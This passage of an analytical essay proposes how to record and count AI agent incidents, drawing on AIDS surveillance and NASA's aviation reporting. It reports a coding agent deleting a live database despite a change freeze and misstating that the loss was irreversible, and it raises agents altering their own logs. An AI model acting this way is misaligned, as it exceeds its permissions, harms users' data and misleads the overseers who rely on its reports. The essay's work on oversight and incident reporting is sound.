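CSIS also wants vendors to include "agent capability sheets" in their contract bids, so that agencies can test high-autonomy systems more thoroughly than advisory tools. A sheet describes the system as proposed, so it is out of date once a customer connects the system to another database. After that, only logs show what the system could do.

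Ezell and colleagues set out which evidence to keep, and separate what belongs in every incident report from what companies should hold for investigators.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept and shared on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted or non-sensitive parts of the log | Full inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps |
| System | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation | Training details; a log of changes for each new version |
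| Tools | Name, version, the actions each tool allows and the access it needs | What the agent tried to do, how it got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Several of these items would answer questions that press reports leave open. A tool's state before and after a command shows whether an agent deleted a disposable copy or the only copy. A change log can show that a cluster of failures began with an update. An exact version number lets an analyst group incidents from the same system even after its maker renames it.

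Pustozerova and colleagues would add delegation, meaning whose identity and permissions the agent used for each tool call. This would have been useful in the Kiro case, where the agent reportedly had its engineers' permissions.

Logs also have to last long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. It kept nothing under its agreements with some customers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. The Act also does not specify fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out.

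### Burden, privacy, gaming and missing facts

A ten-person firm cannot write a forensic report every time its office agent fails, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be mandatory. Software could fill in most of the record, because an agent's scaffolding already handles the tool calls and approvals that the record needs. The firm would have to add only what the logs do not contain, such as whether it recovered its files. Using a short form for every event and a long one for a few would reduce the work further.

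Privacy is harder to reconcile with good records. Logs contain users' requests, passwords and business secrets, and a report can expose them. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into a company in the hope that its mandatory report will reveal confidential information. They recommend publishing broad categories instead of free text, with enough cases in each category that a rare combination does not identify the company. An EU aviation regulation already makes reporting mandatory while removing identifying details and protecting the people who report. But some agent failures are so distinctive that anyone who follows the news could identify them from the categories alone.

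Vendors could also game the record. A company might switch approval on by default, describe its product as supervised and let every customer switch approval off. Recording effective autonomy for each event would expose this. An approval field can still mislead, because a person who has to review a lot of context under time pressure may provide only a "rubber stamp" (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, 2026). Also recording the share of requests the approver refused would help a little, though a low share could mean either a careless approver or a careful agent.

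The agent might alter the logs, or an attacker might design an attack that leaves no trace in the reported fields. Storing logs where the agent cannot change them helps more with the first problem than the second. It doesn't help if a company doesn't report, so outsiders would still need to compare the company's reports with customers' complaints or carry out audits.

The main limit on the property approach is that public reports leave out facts it needs. Kumar and colleagues tried to record tool access in their registry and had to enter "unknown" for all 487 events. Their sources also contained too little information about authority and reversibility to analyse either. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues could not establish from public information on EchoLeak how Copilot's defences worked or why the model followed the hidden instructions.

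No definition can supply facts that are missing from an incident report. Recording an agent's properties therefore suits reports that companies file with access to their own logs, and public databases will have to use fewer fields. Those databases should at least keep "unknown" separate from "no". Suppose 30 of 100 records describe an agent that needed approval, 20 describe one that did not, and 50 don't include this information. The share of agents that needed approval is 30% if the unknowns are counted as "no" and 60% if they are excluded. The records establish only that the share is between 30% and 80%.

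### AIDS cases before and after 1993

Epidemiologists often have to count cases before they are sure of them. For many diseases, they grade each case as suspected, probable or confirmed, based on the strength of the evidence rather than how ill the patient is. A patient with typical symptoms might be a suspected case, one who also had contact with a known patient a probable case, and one with a positive laboratory test a confirmed case.

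Incident trackers could apply the same grades to agent incidents. For example, an incident could be graded as suspected if only one party blames the agent, probable if independent evidence supports that account, and confirmed if logs or the operator's admission establish it. Under these illustrative definitions, the Replit deletion is confirmed. In the Kiro case, the agent's involvement is confirmed because Amazon concedes it, but its role as the cause is at most probable. Publishing a total for each grade would show how much of a rise in incidents came from weakly supported cases.

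Case definitions in medicine also change, which affects who is counted in the statistics. *Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, an official note on the data, lists expansions of the US definition of AIDS in 1985, 1987 and 1993, and another for children in 1994. In 1993, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) added adults and adolescents with HIV who had a very low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, even if they had none of the illnesses that previously defined AIDS. It also added three illnesses to the definition, including tuberculosis of the lungs.

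Reported AIDS cases more than doubled, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. The CDC split the 1993 total by the criteria each case met.

| Cases reported | 1992 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the earlier criteria | 49,016 | 48,068 | −2% |
| Under the added criteria only | – | 55,432 | – |
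| Total | 49,016 | 103,500 | +111% |

The split shows that the new definition caused the jump, but the old definition would not have given exactly 48,068. Once a low CD4 count was enough to report a patient, doctors had less reason to report an illness that also qualified, which would lower the figure. Follow-up of newly reported patients may have uncovered other qualifying illnesses, which would raise it.

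The first year was also unusual because health departments were reporting people whose conditions doctors had diagnosed before the change. Reports fell from 33,875 in the first quarter to 18,957 in the fourth. Anyone who projected the first quarter forward would have greatly overestimated the epidemic.

To keep the trend readable, the CDC then estimated case counts without the change, using a method described in *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*. For each person reported only because of a low CD4 count, researchers used data from other patients to estimate when an AIDS-defining illness would develop. The median time was 19 months. The researchers added these expected diagnoses to the observed ones and adjusted for late reports. This gave about 60,000 cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3% instead of 111%.

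Even the 3% rise is uncertain, because the estimates include people with the three added illnesses, who made up 4% of the 1992 figure and 8% of the 1993 figure. Removing them all would turn the rise into a fall of about 1%. But that would overcorrect, because some of them would have developed an illness on the old list, and the CDC lacked the data to estimate when.

Agent statistics would be harder to repair in this way. The CDC could convert counts under one criterion into counts under another because it knew how HIV usually progresses. Nobody knows as much about how often a blocked attempt to delete a file, for example, would have become a deletion. Whoever changes the definition of an agent incident therefore needs to collect data for both the old and new definitions when making the change.

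### NASA's two million reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. It has operated since 1976 and had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. That is far more than any AI incident database holds, but NASA says the reports cannot show how common a problem is.

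NASA's *Altitude Deviations* (2008) explains why the number of reports doesn't show how often an event happens. NASA received several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, which could have been more than half of all such events or a small fraction of them. One area may seem to have more near-collisions than another only because its pilots are more willing to report them. The total does give a minimum. If 881 reports are accurate and cover separate events, at least 881 events happened.

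Annual totals have the same weakness. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. That drop does not show whether individual flights became safer. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises against using the data to determine trends but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

Several of NASA's procedures would suit agent incidents. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and NASA combines multiple reports of the same event into a single record. It keeps a broad classification of every report but enters fewer than 20% in the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so a large reporting system can use a short form for every incident and a long form for some.

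The FAA also waives penalties for people who report an inadvertent violation within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident, or the person had committed another in the previous five years. A similar waiver could ease developers' fear that a candid report will end up in court. The exception for repeat violations would matter at least as much for a company that kept selling an agent it knew was faulty.

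To protect privacy, NASA removes names, companies and exact times from reports and then destroys the originals, so nobody can verify them afterward. If an agent registry removed the product's name and version, its users could not detect that one update had caused 50 failures. The registry would do better to keep those product details and remove the customer's identity.

NASA also disagrees with Pustozerova and colleagues about free text. They want to avoid it for privacy, whereas NASA considers the reporters' own narratives the most valuable part of its data. Categories are better for counting and narratives are better for working out what went wrong, so a registry could publish the categories and show the narratives only to investigators.

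### A one-page record for the Replit deletion

The specification in the rest of this section is invented. Its fields draw on the proposals above, but no organisation uses it, and nobody has measured how consistently people would fill it in. The record below applies it to the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025. "Not established" marks a fact that can't be confirmed without Replit's own logs or documents.

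| Field | Entry | Basis, or what would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A coding agent deleted a live database | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
| Other records | AI Incident Database 1152; Agent Incident Registry AIR-2025-0061 | Included to prevent double counting |
| System and version | Replit's coding agent; version not established | Replit's change log |
| Tools available | Commands that could alter the database; full list not established | Replit's documentation |
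| Tools used | Several consequential commands; exact text not established | Activity log |
| Authority held | Could change live data; whose credentials it used is not established | Access records |
| Approval required | Yes: a freeze on changes, and a request to see them first | Lemkin's screenshots |
| Approval enforced by software | No | The commands ran |
| Approval given, and by whom | None for the deletion | Lemkin's account |
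| Steps since the last human check | More than one; number not established | Activity log |
| Reversible | Yes, although the agent told Lemkin it was not | Lemkin restored the data |
| Attacker | None known | Press accounts |
| Harm | Realized: lost time and a temporary loss of data | Lemkin's account |
| Known affected parties | 1 customer | Press accounts |
| Evidence grade | Confirmed | The operator's admission |

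The usual labels follow from these entries. The system counts as an agent under NIST's January 2026 definition, the deletion is at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and the entries fit Kumar and colleagues' label, "semi-autonomous." These labels would not change if Replit renamed its agent an "assistant."

A single approval field would be too crude to replace the three. If a coder recorded only that the agent needed approval, the product would look well supervised even though software did not enforce that approval.

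Five of the 15 entries are incomplete even for one of the best-documented agent failures. The gaps matter most for measuring exposure because, without knowing which permissions the agent had, nobody can count the other Replit sessions in which the same deletion was possible.

### One chain of actions, one incident

The proposed counting rule is that one incident is one connected chain of actions, by one agent or by several working together, that harms at least one real party. Five further rules deal with the cases that have caused trouble:

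1. Near misses and demonstrations go into a separate total for hazards.
2. Several reports of one event make one record.
3. Agents belong to the same chain if they share instructions or information, or if the same people direct them.
4. Failures in unconnected runs are separate incidents, even if they have the same cause. Each record carries a code for that cause.
5. A failure that continues in one deployment counts once, in the year of the first known harm.

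Every record also gives the number of runs, actions and affected parties, so that readers can switch to another unit.

Under this rule, the Hugging Face breach is one incident because the agents shared information, and the GTG-1002 campaign is one incident because the same people directed it. If a faulty update made office agents delete files at 40 unrelated firms, that would count as 40 incidents with one cause. Anthropic's four incidents would become seven because they happened in seven apparently unconnected runs, though they might still have four causes. A regulator that published both numbers would show how often agents failed and how many problems developers had to fix.

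Rule 4 builds on the AI Incident Database's term "variant", which Paeth and colleagues describe as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known one. Rule 5 addresses another problem they raise, which is how to count an incident with no exact start or end. In their example, a discriminatory algorithm helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, and editors could treat this as one event or as one event per family. Rule 5 would count it as one incident and record the number of families in the field for affected parties, though a reader who looked only at the incident total would miss how many people it hurt.

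### Runs, actions and hours

Aviation exposure can be measured in several units, and the right one depends on the event. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) mentions passenger trips, flight miles and flight legs, where a leg is one take-off and landing. Legs make sense for landing accidents, since a long flight has no more landings than a short one. The assessment reviewed a NASA survey and criticised its published data for omitting the number of legs, without which nobody could calculate rates.

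The obvious units for measuring software agents' incident rates are runs, actions and hours. A run is one task, from the user's request until the agent stops. With any of these units, the rate can change even when safety has not. In the invented example below, agents cause 10 incidents in 1 million runs, which contain 50 million actions and last 100,000 hours in total. Each row changes one thing about how the agents work and keeps the number of incidents at 10.

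| Unit | Original rate | What changes | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 per million | Users combine two tasks in each run | 20 per million |
| Actions | 0.2 per million | The agent splits its work into twice as many actions | 0.1 per million |
| Hours | 100 per million | The model works twice as fast | 200 per million |

Runs are the easiest unit to understand, but they vary in length. Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands on a task. Hours are ambiguous when agents work in parallel, since 100 agents running for one hour could count as one hour or 100.

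Counting actions comes closer to counting opportunities for harm, but most actions only read or calculate. A better unit would be the consequential action, one that changes, sends, deletes or buys something. It would serve as a denominator for agent incident rates, roughly as flight legs do for aircraft accident rates. However, a log may show that an agent clicked on part of a screen without showing that the click approved a payment. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" and consider it an open problem. Until someone solves this problem, the safest course is to publish rates both per run and per consequential action, and to distrust any trend that appears in only one.

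Developers would not have to fill in the whole record for every run. They could code the same properties for a random sample. Suppose a developer has 5 million runs in a year and codes 10,000 of them. In 12% of the sample, the agent could delete data without approval. The estimated exposure for unapproved deletions is then:

0.12 × 5 million = 600,000 runs

The 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true number probably lies between 568,000 and 632,000. That is precise enough for most purposes, and dividing deletions by this estimate is better than dividing them by all 5 million runs, most of which could not have deleted anything.

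### Coding a period under both definitions

Agents will change, so any definition will need revision. The last part of the proposed specification is a rule for making a change without breaking the series:

1. Publish the old and new wording and the date of the change in advance. NASA did something similar in 2026, when it asked users of its aviation database how planned changes to the database's structure would affect their work.
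2. For at least 12 months, code every incident under both definitions, and do the same for the sample of ordinary runs.
3. Keep collecting the facts that the old definition needs, even for cases that already meet the new one. The CDC's split of the 1993 AIDS cases was inexact partly because reporting under the new criteria affected reporting under the old.
4. Assign incidents to the year in which they happened, so that a backlog of older cases does not look like a surge.
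5. Never compare an old figure with a new one.

In the next invented example, a registry broadens its definition in 2027 to include chatbots with search.

| Year | Definition | Incidents | Runs | Incidents per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Old | 75 | 1.5 million | 50 |
| 2027 | Old | 80 | 2 million | 40 |
| 2027 | New | 150 | 6 million | 25 |
| 2028 | New | 180 | 9 million | 20 |

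Without the double coding, a newspaper could report that incidents had doubled from 75 to 150 in 2027, and a company could reply that the rate had halved from 50 to 25. Under the old definition, incidents rose by 7% and the rate fell by 20%. The rate fell by another 20% in 2028 under the new definition.

The AIDS figures suggest that converting old totals with a fixed factor (here 150 ÷ 80, or about 1.9) would fail, though it would take less work than repeating the overlap in later years. The added criteria accounted for 35% of the cases reported in North Carolina in 1993 and 71% of those in Colorado, so the new definition multiplied the count by roughly 1.5 in North Carolina and 3.4 in Colorado. A factor for agents would probably vary at least as much between a company that mostly sells chatbots and one that mostly sells coding agents. Recoding the old records avoids the problem, but only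 if they include what each system could do and who had approved it.
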